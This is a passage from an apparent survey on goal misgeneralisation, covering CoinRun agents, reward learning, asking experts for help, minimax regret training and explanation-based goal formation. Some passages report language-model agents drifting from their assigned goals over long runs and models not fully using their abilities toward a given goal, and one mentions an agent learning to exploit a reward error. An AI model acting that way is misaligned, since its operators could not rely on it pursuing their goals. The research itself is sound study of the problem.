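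Applying the method to the cargo ship would be difficult. Brown and Young first had to train and test many similar agents to learn which features stood out, and building a fleet of ships to do the same would be impractical. All their agents also used the same kind of network and the same training algorithm, and each was trained only once. The preference for shape is a known tendency of networks that process images this way. The model also adds up the values of visible features, but whether a ship is "in distress" may depend on a combination of a radio message, a list to one side and the state of the sea.

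### Language models that lose or choose a goal

Language models can misgeneralise from a few examples, without further training. Shah and colleagues showed a model called Gopher ten conversations in which a computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then solved a sum. When they gave it sums with no unknowns, it often asked for a value it already had, such as the 6 in 6 + 2, before it answered. The examples fitted both "ask for the values you need" and "always ask something first".

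More recent studies have tested language models as agents. *Technical Report* (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and ran them through long simulations, some exceeding 140,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In one setting, the agents had to switch goals. The longer they had spent working toward an instrumental goal (one that serves as a means to another), the more the goals they stated at the end differed from the assigned goal. They usually stated a mixture of the assigned goal and a competing one. The assigned goal stayed in the instructions throughout, so this failure is not a simple case of ambiguous training. One possible explanation is that agents treat a long record of working on something else as evidence about what to do next, and this evidence can outweigh the instruction.

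If a designer used a language model to select goals, it would also matter which goals the model chose when nobody assigned one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people explored gradually, and different people chose different goals. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. The task had no single correct goal, so the models' choices were not errors in themselves. But they are a reason to doubt that a language model will choose the goals a person would, although this was a laboratory task and newer models may behave differently.

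### Learning a reward instead of a policy

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent works out the reward behind an expert's choices and then maximises it, instead of copying the choices. If the agent knew that the captain valued saving lives, it could work out that the burning ferry mattered more than the anchored fishing boat. But several rewards can explain the same choices, so the expert's goal is still ambiguous.

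Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights for someone called Alice. It assumes that she scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it looks for weights that explain her past choices. Her real score is

−cost − 5 × stops − 3 if the flight is at night

but the assistant might settle on

cost − 5 × stops + 2 if the flight is at night

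The table gives one of Alice's past choices and an invented new one.

| | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice, the flight Alice took | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice, alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice, alternative | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice, cheap flight | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New choice, expensive flight | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

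Both formulas correctly pick the flight Alice took. In the past, she always took the only direct flight, so the records give clear evidence that she dislikes stops but hardly any about cost or night flights. When both flights are direct, the assistant books the expensive night flight.

Asking people to compare outcomes does not automatically solve the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a learned reward relied on the wrong features even after many comparisons. If Alice compared a thousand more pairs of flights, and the better one was always the only direct flight, her answers would still not show how she felt about night flights. The assistant needs a comparison between two flights that the competing formulas rank differently.

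### Asking about goals that would tell two explanations apart

In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) built a system that looks for such questions. The system learns from one demonstration, in which someone moves shapes on a flat surface, and must then achieve the same goal with the shapes in new positions. If a triangle ends up between a circle and a square, the goal may have been to put the triangle to the left of the square, close to the circle, or both.

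The system, GEM (Graph-based Equivalence Mappings), represents the goal as a set of relationships between pairs of objects. If E is the set of pairs that matter, the reward for a state is

R = (1 ÷ |E|) × the sum of r(x_i, x_j) over all pairs in E

where |E| is the number of pairs and r measures how well objects i and j are placed relative to each other. GEM begins by assuming that every pair matters and learns a reward that fits the demonstration. It then repeats these steps:

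1. It proposes a change to its explanation. For example, it may drop a pair, or assume that only the distance between two objects matters and not their direction.
2. It adjusts the reward to fit the new explanation.
3. It looks for an arrangement that scores high on the new reward and low on the old one.
4. It moves the objects into that arrangement and asks the person whether this would be an acceptable result.
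5. If the answer is yes, it keeps the new explanation. Otherwise, it returns to the old one and remembers the arrangement as a bad example.

Suppose GEM is testing the hypothesis that the square is irrelevant. It moves the square far away, leaves the triangle beside the circle, and asks whether the new arrangement still meets the goal. A yes means that the square's position did not matter. Asking about the original arrangement would not have distinguished the two explanations, because both predict a yes.

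GEM's questions depend on a disagreement between two explanations, each of which may fit everything so far, whereas T-ARTUE's depend on low confidence. In the cargo ship example, the equivalent would be to simulate the ship arriving beside the anchored fishing boat while the ferry burned, and to ask the captain whether that would be a success.

Netanyahu and colleagues tested GEM on eight tasks, with a program answering its questions. The reward it learned from the demonstration alone failed in the new arrangements, but after the questions GEM performed well on all eight tasks. A version that asked random questions did not learn a reward that worked in the new arrangements, and neither did an earlier method called ReQueST. On a ninth task, three people each answered 30 questions, and GEM correctly inferred that only the distance between two circles mattered. Each question took about a minute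 because the system had to retrain, so teaching this simple goal took about half an hour.

GEM can only test explanations it can express, which involve pairs of objects and two kinds of irrelevance, direction and distance. It can't find a rule that applies only when a third object is present. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 3 with three objects to 45 with ten. Finally, GEM assumes a planner that can reach any physically possible arrangement, so it addresses what the goal is but not how to achieve it.

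### Habits or goals

"Move right" may not deserve to be called a goal. The CoinRun agent could have learned a habit of running right and jumping over things, without representing anything it was trying to reach. Shah and colleagues avoid the issue by saying that an agent has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing the corresponding task well, whatever is going on inside it. This definition is enough to establish that the agent failed. But whether the agent has a habit or a goal matters for predicting what it will do next, because an agent with a goal will look for another route when something blocks the usual one, and an agent with only a habit won't.

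Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure the difference. Let b be a record of the agent's behaviour. They calculate

p_agent(b) = sum over goals R of p(b | R) × η(R)

p_device(b) = sum over fixed rules d of p(b | d) × η(d)

where η is how plausible each goal or rule seemed beforehand. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger. They tried this on example paths through a small grid. One path led efficiently to the place where the target had been in training, although the target had moved. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this path came from a goal. In another example, the agent had memorised a route and moved at random when it started somewhere else, and the probability fell to 0.07. These examples were simple enough to list every possible goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, and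 they did not apply it to CoinRun.

The evidence that the CoinRun agent learned a goal is mixed. It got through levels it had never seen, which takes more than a memorised series of moves. But it also ran straight through the wall where the level should have ended, which fits a habit of going right better than a goal of reaching the end. Brown and Young's agents are more convincing evidence of learned goals, because they found their way through new mazes to the object they preferred, and their preferences were fairly consistent.

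A language model that does badly at its assigned task may be pursuing the right goal without using its full abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they have been given, and found that most did not use them fully. To tell underused abilities apart from a wrong goal, a tester has to check whether the model's behaviour would score well on some other goal, as the CoinRun agent's did on reaching the right-hand side.

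Blocking the route reveals little about an agent with a separate planner. The planner will find a way around a sandbank whatever goal it receives, and an engineer can read that goal directly. Any habit would be in the goal selector, which might return "give aid" whenever it detects a stopped vessel. An engineer can check for this by changing the features of the situation instead of the route, for example by having the distress call come from a moving ferry while a fishing boat lies at anchor nearby. The test is easy to run in a simulator, but someone has to suspect that the selector is detecting stopped vessels instead of vessels in distress.

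## Asking for help and training on more varied situations

Researchers have tried two ways of handling unfamiliar situations and wrong goals without a designer having to suspect a particular mistake in advance. One lets the agent hand a decision to an expert when the situation looks unfamiliar. The other uses a program that searches for situations in which the agent does badly and trains the agent on them.

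### Signs that a situation is unfamiliar

To ask for help at the right time, the agent needs a number that goes up when its training no longer applies. One candidate is the distance between its current situation and the nearest case in its stored data. When fire broke out in the cargo ship's hold, that distance was 282, while in training it had never been more than 10. A ship that asked for help at any distance above 10 would have called its operator. Camera images need a more complex measure, because two images of the same scene can differ in thousands of pixels. Deep SVDD, a common method, trains a network to map all the training images into as small a sphere as possible, then measures how far from the centre a new image lands.

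An agent could also decide when to ask for help by measuring how uncertain its output is. Suppose the ship's network gives delivery a probability of 50%, shelter 30% and aid 20%. The highest probability is low, the margin between the top two is only 20 points, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, is 1.03 out of a possible 1.10. If the probabilities were 98%, 1% and 1%, the margin would be 97 points and the entropy 0.11. These measures take almost no extra computation, since the network calculates the probabilities anyway. But they would not have led the network that gave delivery 99.3% during the fire to ask for help.

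The agent can also detect novel situations by comparing several models. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (*ThriftyDAgger*, 2021) trained a group of policies, each on a different random sample of the expert's demonstrations. The policies tend to agree where the demonstrations make clear what to do and may differ elsewhere, so the variance of their outputs serves as a measure of novelty. *HG-DAgger* (2018) used a similar measure and learned its threshold from the moments when a person watching the robot took over.

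Hoque and colleagues added an estimate of risk, because a familiar situation can still be difficult. For example, the cargo ship may have often come alongside other vessels in a swell and still fail at it half the time. Their robot learned a Q-value that estimated its chance of completing the task from its current position, and it asked for help when that chance was too low, even if the situation was familiar.

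### Choosing a threshold

Whichever signal the agent uses, someone has to decide how high it must go before the agent asks for help. The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off for a ship that makes 1,000 decisions and would get 20 wrong without help.

| Ask when the highest probability is below | Requests | Mistakes prevented | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 80% | 100 | 12 | 8 |
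| 95% | 300 | 15 | 5 |

The first 20 requests prevent six mistakes, but going from 100 requests to 300 prevents only three more. The ship makes the last five mistakes with more than 95% confidence, so catching them would mean asking about nearly everything.

Hoque and colleagues let the expert choose the share of decisions they are willing to handle, and the program calculates the thresholds from that. If the share is 5% and the robot has visited 2,000 states, the program sets the novelty threshold at the 100th highest value so far, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Since either signal can trigger a request, the total could reach 10%. In a trial, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best algorithm, the robots did 80% better and the people did 58% better at their own task. Well-timed requests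 clearly helped, but these robots were inserting pegs and had the right goal throughout.

### An agent that asks at the wrong end of the level

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent that had learned the wrong goal could succeed by asking for help. The agent trained in CoinRun, again with the coin always at the right-hand end. The expert it could ask was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of these levels and could ask the expert for one move at each step.

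The researchers tried five measures of output uncertainty and set the thresholds based on the agent's behaviour in its training levels. With each measure, the agent performed better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the five measures did not differ significantly. Deep SVDD did better when it used the agent's internal representation of the image, but barely better when it used the image itself.

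Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. When each method handed over the same share of decisions, asking at random clearly beat all five uncertainty measures and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

This is because the agent asked most often at the far wall, where the coin had always been in training, and seldom when it reached the coin. By the time it was uncertain, it had already passed the coin. Random requests also come earlier in the level. If the coin is 20 steps away and the agent has a 10% chance of asking at each step, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one move from the expert before it passes the coin.

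Another result suggests that moving the coin hardly affected the agent's overall confidence. A threshold that would have triggered requests for help at 20% of steps in training also triggered them at very close to 20% of steps in the new levels. If the misplaced coin had made the agent less confident, that share should have gone up.

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the new levels to choose which agent should act at each step. This wouldn't work in practice, because it requires advance access to the new situations. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. The program that worked from the image asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The program that worked from the first agent's internal representation asked at 6.1% of steps with the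 coin in view and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. The agent's requests for help near ledges are only indirect evidence for this, since asking there was also a good strategy. But the conclusion fits the earlier finding by Shah and colleagues that making the coin invisible hardly changed an agent's score.

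### Confidence in the wrong goal

The cargo ship's encounter with the ferry shows how each signal can fail. The ship has learned to go to whichever vessel has stopped. The anchored fishing boat has plainly stopped, so the ship's network might give it 97%, as it would in an ordinary rescue. An agent's uncertainty reflects how clearly its learned goal favors one option, and here the learned goal is wrong.

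Comparing several models may not help either. If "stopped" is easier to learn than "in distress", five networks trained on the same rescues could all learn "stopped", and would then agree about the fishing boat. How far a new situation is from the stored data depends on how the designers describe it. If the record has 50 facts and the only new one is that the vessel calling for help is under way, the other 49 still match a stored rescue. If the record doesn't include the vessel's speed, every fact matches.

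Asking at random avoids this problem because it ignores confidence. But it worked in CoinRun partly because the agent made many small choices on its way to the coin, and each was another chance to ask. An agent that chooses goals may make the decisive choice only once. A ship that asks about a random 10% of its goals has a 10% chance of asking whether to go to the ferry or the fishing boat before it sets off.

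### Nineteen environments

CoinRun is a single game, whereas *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of asking for help across 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot tasks. In each, the agent trained under one set of conditions and was then tested under harder or less familiar ones, such as a larger grid, a more difficult level, or objects with new shapes and colours. The expert was another program, and the score combined the agent's success with a penalty for using the expert's help.

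Danesh and colleagues did not let the agent meet the expert or the new conditions during training, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. So they trained a weaker copy of the agent, for example on 10 demonstrations instead of 100. In the training environments, the weaker copy acted as the agent and the real agent acted as the expert. They chose the threshold that worked best for this pair and used it for the real agent and expert. Methods that set their thresholds this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

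No method for deciding when to ask for help was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Measures of output uncertainty significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had looked more promising in CoinRun. A designer therefore can't assume that a signal with a good general reputation will work for a new task.

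The researchers also tested which part of the process was at fault. Choosing the threshold with perfect knowledge of the new conditions made little difference in most environments. But performance improved substantially in ten of the 19 when they replaced the rule for asking with one trained on the new conditions with the expert present. The thresholds were mostly good enough, and the main problem was that a single number such as confidence is too crude a basis for deciding when to ask.

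The gap was widest in the robot tasks. In a box-packing task, the best practical method scored 0.73, while the worst of the rules trained on the new conditions scored 0.83. In the other four robot tasks, the gap was about 21% to 40%. Practical methods came close to the best possible results in three environments. In one of these, falling into lava ended the attempt, so the agent's confidence dropped sharply just where it needed help.

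These tests mainly made the agents less able to do their tasks, for example by making the CoinRun levels harder, and did not deliberately set up a conflict between two goals. The results are therefore good evidence about agents that lack the skill to handle a new situation, but weaker evidence about agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

### What asking requires of the expert

Like T-ARTUE's oracles, the experts in both studies answered immediately and usually well. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared methods in which an agent consults an existing controller while it learns. The researchers deliberately made the controllers worse. Each method did best on one type of task and failed on others. One did worse than learning without an expert, even though the expert was about as good as an agent could become by itself.

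*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) establishes mathematical limits on how far an agent can reduce its requests for help. The agent must avoid any irreparable mistake, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at every step. For example, a ship that is 99.9% safe at each decision has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions. The agent can learn about its safety only by asking an expert.

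Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks an expert for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the expert would always have avoided it. But if the expert's policy belongs to a family that a standard learning algorithm could learn, the agent can become almost as safe as the expert while the share of decisions it asks about falls towards zero.

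Both results assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If x is the current situation and x′ is one the agent has asked about, following the advice for x′ in x can change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by no more than

L × ‖x − x′‖

where the second factor is the distance between the two situations and L is some fixed number. An agent can then act alone near situations it has asked about and ask everywhere else, a rule that *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends to worlds where actions have permanent effects. For the ferry, the assumption holds only if the description of the situation puts a moving vessel in distress far from a stopped one. If the two are close together, L has to be enormous, and the agent would have to ask about nearly every rescue.

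As with T-ARTUE, none of these methods helps a vehicle that is out of contact.

### How minimax regret finds revealing situations

Designers can do more before the vehicle leaves by changing what it trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests a method that looks for training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. This shortfall is called regret. If V(π, θ) is the average reward that policy π earns in level θ, its regret is

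G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum covers every possible policy π′. The table gives the regret of the ship that goes to stopped vessels, using the earlier rewards of 10 points for a delivery and 100 for a rescue.

| Voyage | Best possible reward | Ship's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped vessel calls for help | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| A moving ferry calls for help near an anchored boat | 110 | 10 | 100 |
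| Ice blocks every route | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ferry voyage has the highest regret because it is the only one in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces the ship's reward. A search for the lowest reward would have chosen the icebound voyage, where nothing the ship does matters. The researchers confirmed this in a maze game. When they searched for levels with low reward, about 80% of the levels collected in most trials were impossible to solve, and the agents did not become competent at any kind of level.

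Ordinary training minimises average regret over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training minimises the highest regret that an adversary, a program that chooses the levels, can produce. One version works as follows:

1. The adversary generates a batch of new levels, runs the current agent on them and estimates its regret in each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of limited size.
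3. The agent trains on levels from the store, mostly those with the highest regret.
4. The adversary updates its estimates, and levels that the agent has mastered give way to others.

A more advanced version called ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the altered copies with high regret, so one revealing level can lead to many more.

In the earlier example, one training voyage in 1,000 was like the ferry voyage, so the wrong goal lowered the ship's score by only 0.1 points per voyage on average. Now suppose the adversary has a store of ten voyages. It generates 1,000 voyages, keeps the ferry voyage, which has a regret of 100, and fills the other nine places with voyages that have almost no regret. Even if it picked training voyages from the store at random, one in ten would be the ferry voyage, and the wrong goal would lower the ship's score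 by 10 points per voyage on average. Once the ship has learned to help the ferry, its regret on that voyage drops to zero, and the adversary switches to the voyages where its regret is now highest.

An agent that can see everything relevant about a level could in theory play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, including levels that were rare or absent in the original mixture. But if the agent can't see everything relevant, there may be no policy that does well in every level, and the guarantee is weaker.

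### How rare the revealing levels could be

The researchers tested the method on three maze games in which a mouse earns points for reaching cheese or opening chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from a substitute, from 10% down to 0.001%, and also tried none. They then tested the agents only on levels that made this distinction.

| | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a dish | Keys and chests |
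|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute goal | Go to the top-left corner | Go to the dish | Collect more keys than needed |
| Revealing levels | Cheese is elsewhere | Cheese and dish are apart | More keys than chests |
| Share that ordinary training needed | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |
| Lowest share tested at which ACCEL worked with exact regret | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

With exact regret, ACCEL needed only one revealing level in 100,000, far fewer than ordinary training did. In the corner game, every version of regret training still worked when 1% of levels were revealing, but ordinary training did not. Regret training took about twice as long, but ordinary training did not catch up when given more time. In the dish game, at the lowest shares of revealing levels, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret methods did after 200 million.

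The share of revealing levels needed depends on how conspicuous the substitute is. In the dish game, the researchers deliberately included the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once. When they included each position once, even ordinary training worked fairly well with very few revealing levels. So we can't use the 1% figure to estimate how many revealing voyages a cargo ship would need.

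ACCEL's best results also relied on knowing the exact regret, which is rarely possible. The researchers calculated it by using a separate program to find the best solution to each maze. Without such a program, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward, and in these experiments it used the highest reward the agent had earned in each level. In the keys-and-chests game, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in the revealing levels, so the estimates were too low. The adversary then favoured the wrong levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

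The cargo ship could have the same problem. If it has never gone to the ferry, its best and usual rewards on that voyage are both 10. The estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 100, so the adversary discards the one voyage that would have corrected the ship. This method can therefore fail to detect a firmly established wrong goal, much as a measure of confidence does. Occasional random choices in training would help, because one successful rescue of the ferry would raise the estimate to 100.

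Regret training also left gaps in some agents that usually found the cheese. When the researchers placed it in each of 122 positions in the same maze, these agents still missed it in particular places.

### What the generator and the reward must supply

The adversary can only use situations that its generator or its edits can produce. When the generator produced no revealing levels and the edits could not create any, regret training failed too. When edits could move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL succeeded even though the original mixture contained no revealing levels. For the ship, the simulator must be able to put a distress call on a moving vessel, even if nobody has thought to test that combination. This is a much weaker requirement than knowing about the mistake, but a simulator that attaches distress calls only to drifting wrecks would not meet it. Brown and Young's predictions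 of which features an agent will pursue could help designers decide what to vary in the simulator.

The reward also has to be right in the rare situations that the adversary finds. If the designers awarded the 100 points for arriving beside a stopped vessel, because in their examples that always meant a rescue, the ship's regret on the ferry voyage would be zero. The opposite mistake could be worse. If a programming error gave 500 points for a rare combination of events, the adversary would find high regret there, and the ship would practise that combination until it learned to exploit the error. In ordinary training, the combination might have come up too rarely for the error to matter.

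Regret training can't expose the ship to a fire in the hold if the simulator has no fires. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests expert help as an alternative when designers can't produce situations that reveal a wrongly learned goal before deployment. Asking for help has a good chance of working for the fire, because a hold temperature of 300 degrees is far from anything in the stored data. The ferry is harder to recognise as unfamiliar but easy to simulate, so regret training suits it better.

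## Working out goals from explanations

A ship's captain who had never dealt with a fire in the hold would still try to put it out, because captains know that fire can destroy a ship and its cargo. An agent that has learned only which goals went with which past situations lacks this kind of knowledge. If it knew what causes what, it could find the cause of an unexpected event and make removing that cause its goal.

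*Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, by Kondrakunta, Gogineni, Molineaux, Cox and colleagues, describes an agent that works out goals from explanations. It follows the goal-driven autonomy cycle, but checks whether a discrepancy is a problem before explaining it. Unexpected loud music, for example, is a problem for someone studying for an exam but not for someone doing laundry. ARTUE, the agent from earlier work led by Molineaux, explained every discrepancy and decided whether to respond only when formulating goals.

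### A mine outside the lane and a mine inside it

The agent controls a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour before ships pass through. Clearing the whole harbour would take too long, so the ships keep to a single lane. The agent starts with three goals: clear one area of the lane, clear a second area, and return home. It expects to find mines only in those two areas.

On its way to the first area, the vehicle detects a mine at location b, outside the lane. This is a discrepancy, but the agent finds no explanation that makes it a problem, so it continues with its plan. After clearing the first area, it detects another mine at location e, inside the lane. This time it finds such an explanation, whose root cause is that there is a mine at e and e is in the lane. The agent forms the goal of having no mine at e, and the planner works out how to clear the mine.

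Formally, a discrepancy d is a problem if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent observes d but did not expect it.
2. The agent already has a goal that no plan can achieve without first removing d.
3. An explanation traces d to a root cause that was not one of the agent's own goals.

The table applies the second condition to the cargo ship, assuming that its only goal is to deliver its cargo.

| Surprise | Can the ship deliver its cargo without removing the surprise? | Is it a problem? |
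|---|---|---|
| A fishing boat passes at a distance | Yes | No |
| Fire breaks out in the hold | No | Yes |
| A burning ferry calls for help | Yes | No |

The test gives the right answer for the fire, but the ship would sail past the burning ferry. It would stop only if it already had a goal such as keeping people nearby alive, which no plan could achieve while the ferry burned. With that goal, the ship would have no reason to confuse the ferry with the anchored fishing boat, because nobody on the fishing boat is in danger. The test can therefore derive new goals from existing ones, but somebody has to supply the initial goals.

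The mine example has the same gap. The vehicle could clear both areas and return home without dealing with the mine at location e. That mine threatens the ships, but their safe passage is not one of the vehicle's goals. The program got the right answer because its designers had already written down that a mine in the lane is a problem.

### How the agent finds an explanation

The designers stored this knowledge in explanation patterns, which are templates that link a surprise to its possible causes. A 2019 version of the work by Kondrakunta and colleagues includes a pattern for mines with three parts:

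- **The surprise:** the vehicle detects a mine.
- **What must be true now:** the vehicle is at a particular location.
- **The assumed causes:** an enemy exists, its submarine was in the area, and it laid mines there.

When a surprise matches a pattern, the program checks the pattern's second part and fills in the specific vehicle, mine and location. It then works backwards through the causes until it reaches those the agent can act on. A separate function takes each person, vessel or object responsible and returns the goal of removing it. Here the enemy vessel explains the mine, so the new goal is to apprehend it, which could also prevent more mines.

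Removing a cause is not always possible or desirable. The cargo ship can't remove a storm, so it needs another way to arrive at the goal of shelter. An explosion requires both a mine and a ship, so removing either would prevent it, and the agent needs further knowledge to rule out removing the ship. Kondrakunta and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general definition of the right goals to adopt after recognising a problem.

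### Responding to some surprises, all of them or none

The researchers compared their agent with an eager agent, which tried to fix every discrepancy, and a baseline agent, which ignored them all. In the mine-clearing test, six ships tried to cross the harbour at low, medium and high densities of mines. The researchers gave the vehicle a head start of 0 to 2 seconds of simulated time and averaged the results of ten runs for each scenario. The table shows typical progress.

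| Head start | Baseline agent | Eager agent | Problem-recognising agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Has cleared the first area | Has cleared mines outside the lane and the first area | Has cleared the first area and some other mines in the lane |
| 1 second | Has cleared both areas and is going home | Is clearing mines in the lane | Has cleared some mines between the areas and some in the second area |

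At medium and high densities, two more ships crossed safely with the problem-recognising agent than with the eager one. At low density, the agents did almost equally well because few mines lay outside the lane to waste time on. Without a head start, few ships crossed with either agent, and a head start of more than 1.5 seconds made no further difference. Ignoring harmless surprises therefore helped when there were many of them and time was short.

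In the second test, the agent ran an institution and tried to improve its reputation by introducing 200 policies. The institution started with a reputation of 500 points and a budget of $4,000, and each policy cost $25. A policy that employees accepted added 5 points. If employees objected, the agent could pay to settle the disagreement, which left the reputation unchanged, or ignore the objection and lose points. Each disagreement had a random intensity from 1 to 100, and the problem-recognising agent settled only those it considered likely to lead to a strike, using a threshold of 35.

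The baseline agent's reputation was negative by the 50th policy and kept falling. The eager agent was slightly ahead of the problem-recognising agent between policies 50 and 120, but it ran out of money at policy 140 and its reputation began to drop. The problem-recognising agent's reputation kept rising until around policy 150.

Kondrakunta and colleagues conclude that their agent should do better over time. It did spend its budget more carefully, but even if it never settled a disagreement, $4,000 plus interest would pay for only about 165 policies. It would therefore also run out of money before the end, and the test provides little evidence of how long its lead would last.

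The threshold also made the task easier. The penalty for ignoring a disagreement doubled at exactly the intensity where the agent started to treat disagreements as problems, from 0.34 points at intensity 34 to 0.70 at intensity 35. At intensity 90, it was 11.7. Both experiments show that it is useful to know which surprises matter, but the designers supplied that knowledge, so neither experiment tested whether an agent could work it out.

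### Does this handle novelty?

Kondrakunta and colleagues present goal reasoning as a way to solve novel problems, and their agent can handle some kinds of novelty. One pattern applies to a mine anywhere in the lane, including places where nobody has demonstrated mine clearing. If the harbour authorities moved the lane, the agent would use the same pattern to pick out different mines without new examples, while an agent that had copied past choices might keep clearing the old lane.

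The agent would still have to drop goals that the move had made pointless. Kondrakunta and colleagues suggest adding goal monitors, which keep checking whether a goal still makes sense. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) develops monitors for goals the agent formed in response to a surprise.

A new kind of event is much harder for the agent to handle. The researchers wrote every explanation pattern by hand and assumed that exactly one would match each problem. If no pattern matches, the agent concludes that there is no problem. A cargo ship without a pattern for fire would detect the heat in its hold, find no explanation, and continue to port. The formal test would identify the fire as a problem if the planner's model included the effect of fire on cargo, but the program matches patterns instead of applying that test.

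The agent therefore still depends on experts, who now supply knowledge of causes instead of examples of goals. This can be an improvement, because one fact about causes can support many goals. From the fact that fire destroys cargo, the cargo ship's agent can derive the goals of putting out a fire in the ship's hold, keeping away from a burning vessel, and refusing to load something that might ignite. Examples of those three choices might not reveal what they have in common. But if an expert leaves out a cause, every goal that depends on it will be incomplete.

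Some agents construct explanations instead of retrieving them. Dannenhauer and colleagues use a program called DiscoverHistory, which looks for events that could have caused a surprise. It needs a model of what can happen, but not a complete pattern for every surprise. Molineaux and Aha point out that an agent can learn missing parts of its model from surprises it can't explain.

### Recovering when the model is incomplete

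Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, studied robots whose planners left out something important. In their simplest example, a robot has to move along a row of cells and switch on a light. Its planner covers moving and using the switch, but not doors. When the robot reaches a closed door, its next move fails and it detects that it is stuck.

The robot then learns a bridge policy, which gets it from the point of failure to a place where the planner can take over again:

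1. From the stuck position, the robot tries its existing skills and low-level movements.
2. It can also choose a special action that hands control back to the planner. The planner makes a new plan and follows it until the robot succeeds, gets stuck again or runs out of time.
3. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it achieves the original goal and 0 otherwise. It uses a form of deep Q-learning to learn which actions lead to the reward.

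Each action the robot takes before the reward multiplies the reward's value by 0.8. If the robot opens the only door in its way with two actions and then calls the planner, the result is worth 0.8², or 0.64. If it wastes five actions first, the result is worth 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. The robot therefore learns to open the door quickly and leave the rest to the planner.

Li and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments: the row of cells, a building with up to 25 rooms, and a coffee-making task in which the robot has to turn a jug before it can grasp it. They repeated each experiment eight times with different random seeds. The method learned far more efficiently than reinforcement learning without a planner. In the two environments with doors, it needed only about 150 practice attempts, and the robot could then reuse what it had learned to get through several doors in larger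 layouts. When the robot could not call the planner, it got stuck again after dealing with the first obstacle.

This is good evidence that an agent can recover from an obstacle its designers left out. But the planner's model still doesn't include doors, so the robot walks into each one, gets stuck and switches to the bridge policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single bridge policy would not cope with several kinds of novelty. To simplify learning, they limited the policy to the nearest object the robot can interact with, but they expect this limit to be inadequate in more realistic settings.

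The method would be hard to use on the cargo ship. A door makes an action fail immediately, but a ship with a burning hold can keep steering well for some time. Even if the ship detected the problem, it could not practise on 150 real fires. The robot also had the right goal throughout and only had to learn how to reach it.

### Teaching language models reasons as well as examples

Developers can also teach language models reasons, rather than only examples or rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) explains the reasons behind its rules so that the model could work out the rules itself and act well in situations they don't anticipate. Anthropic keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour, partly because they make a model more predictable. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's guidance around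 five values, also to improve judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

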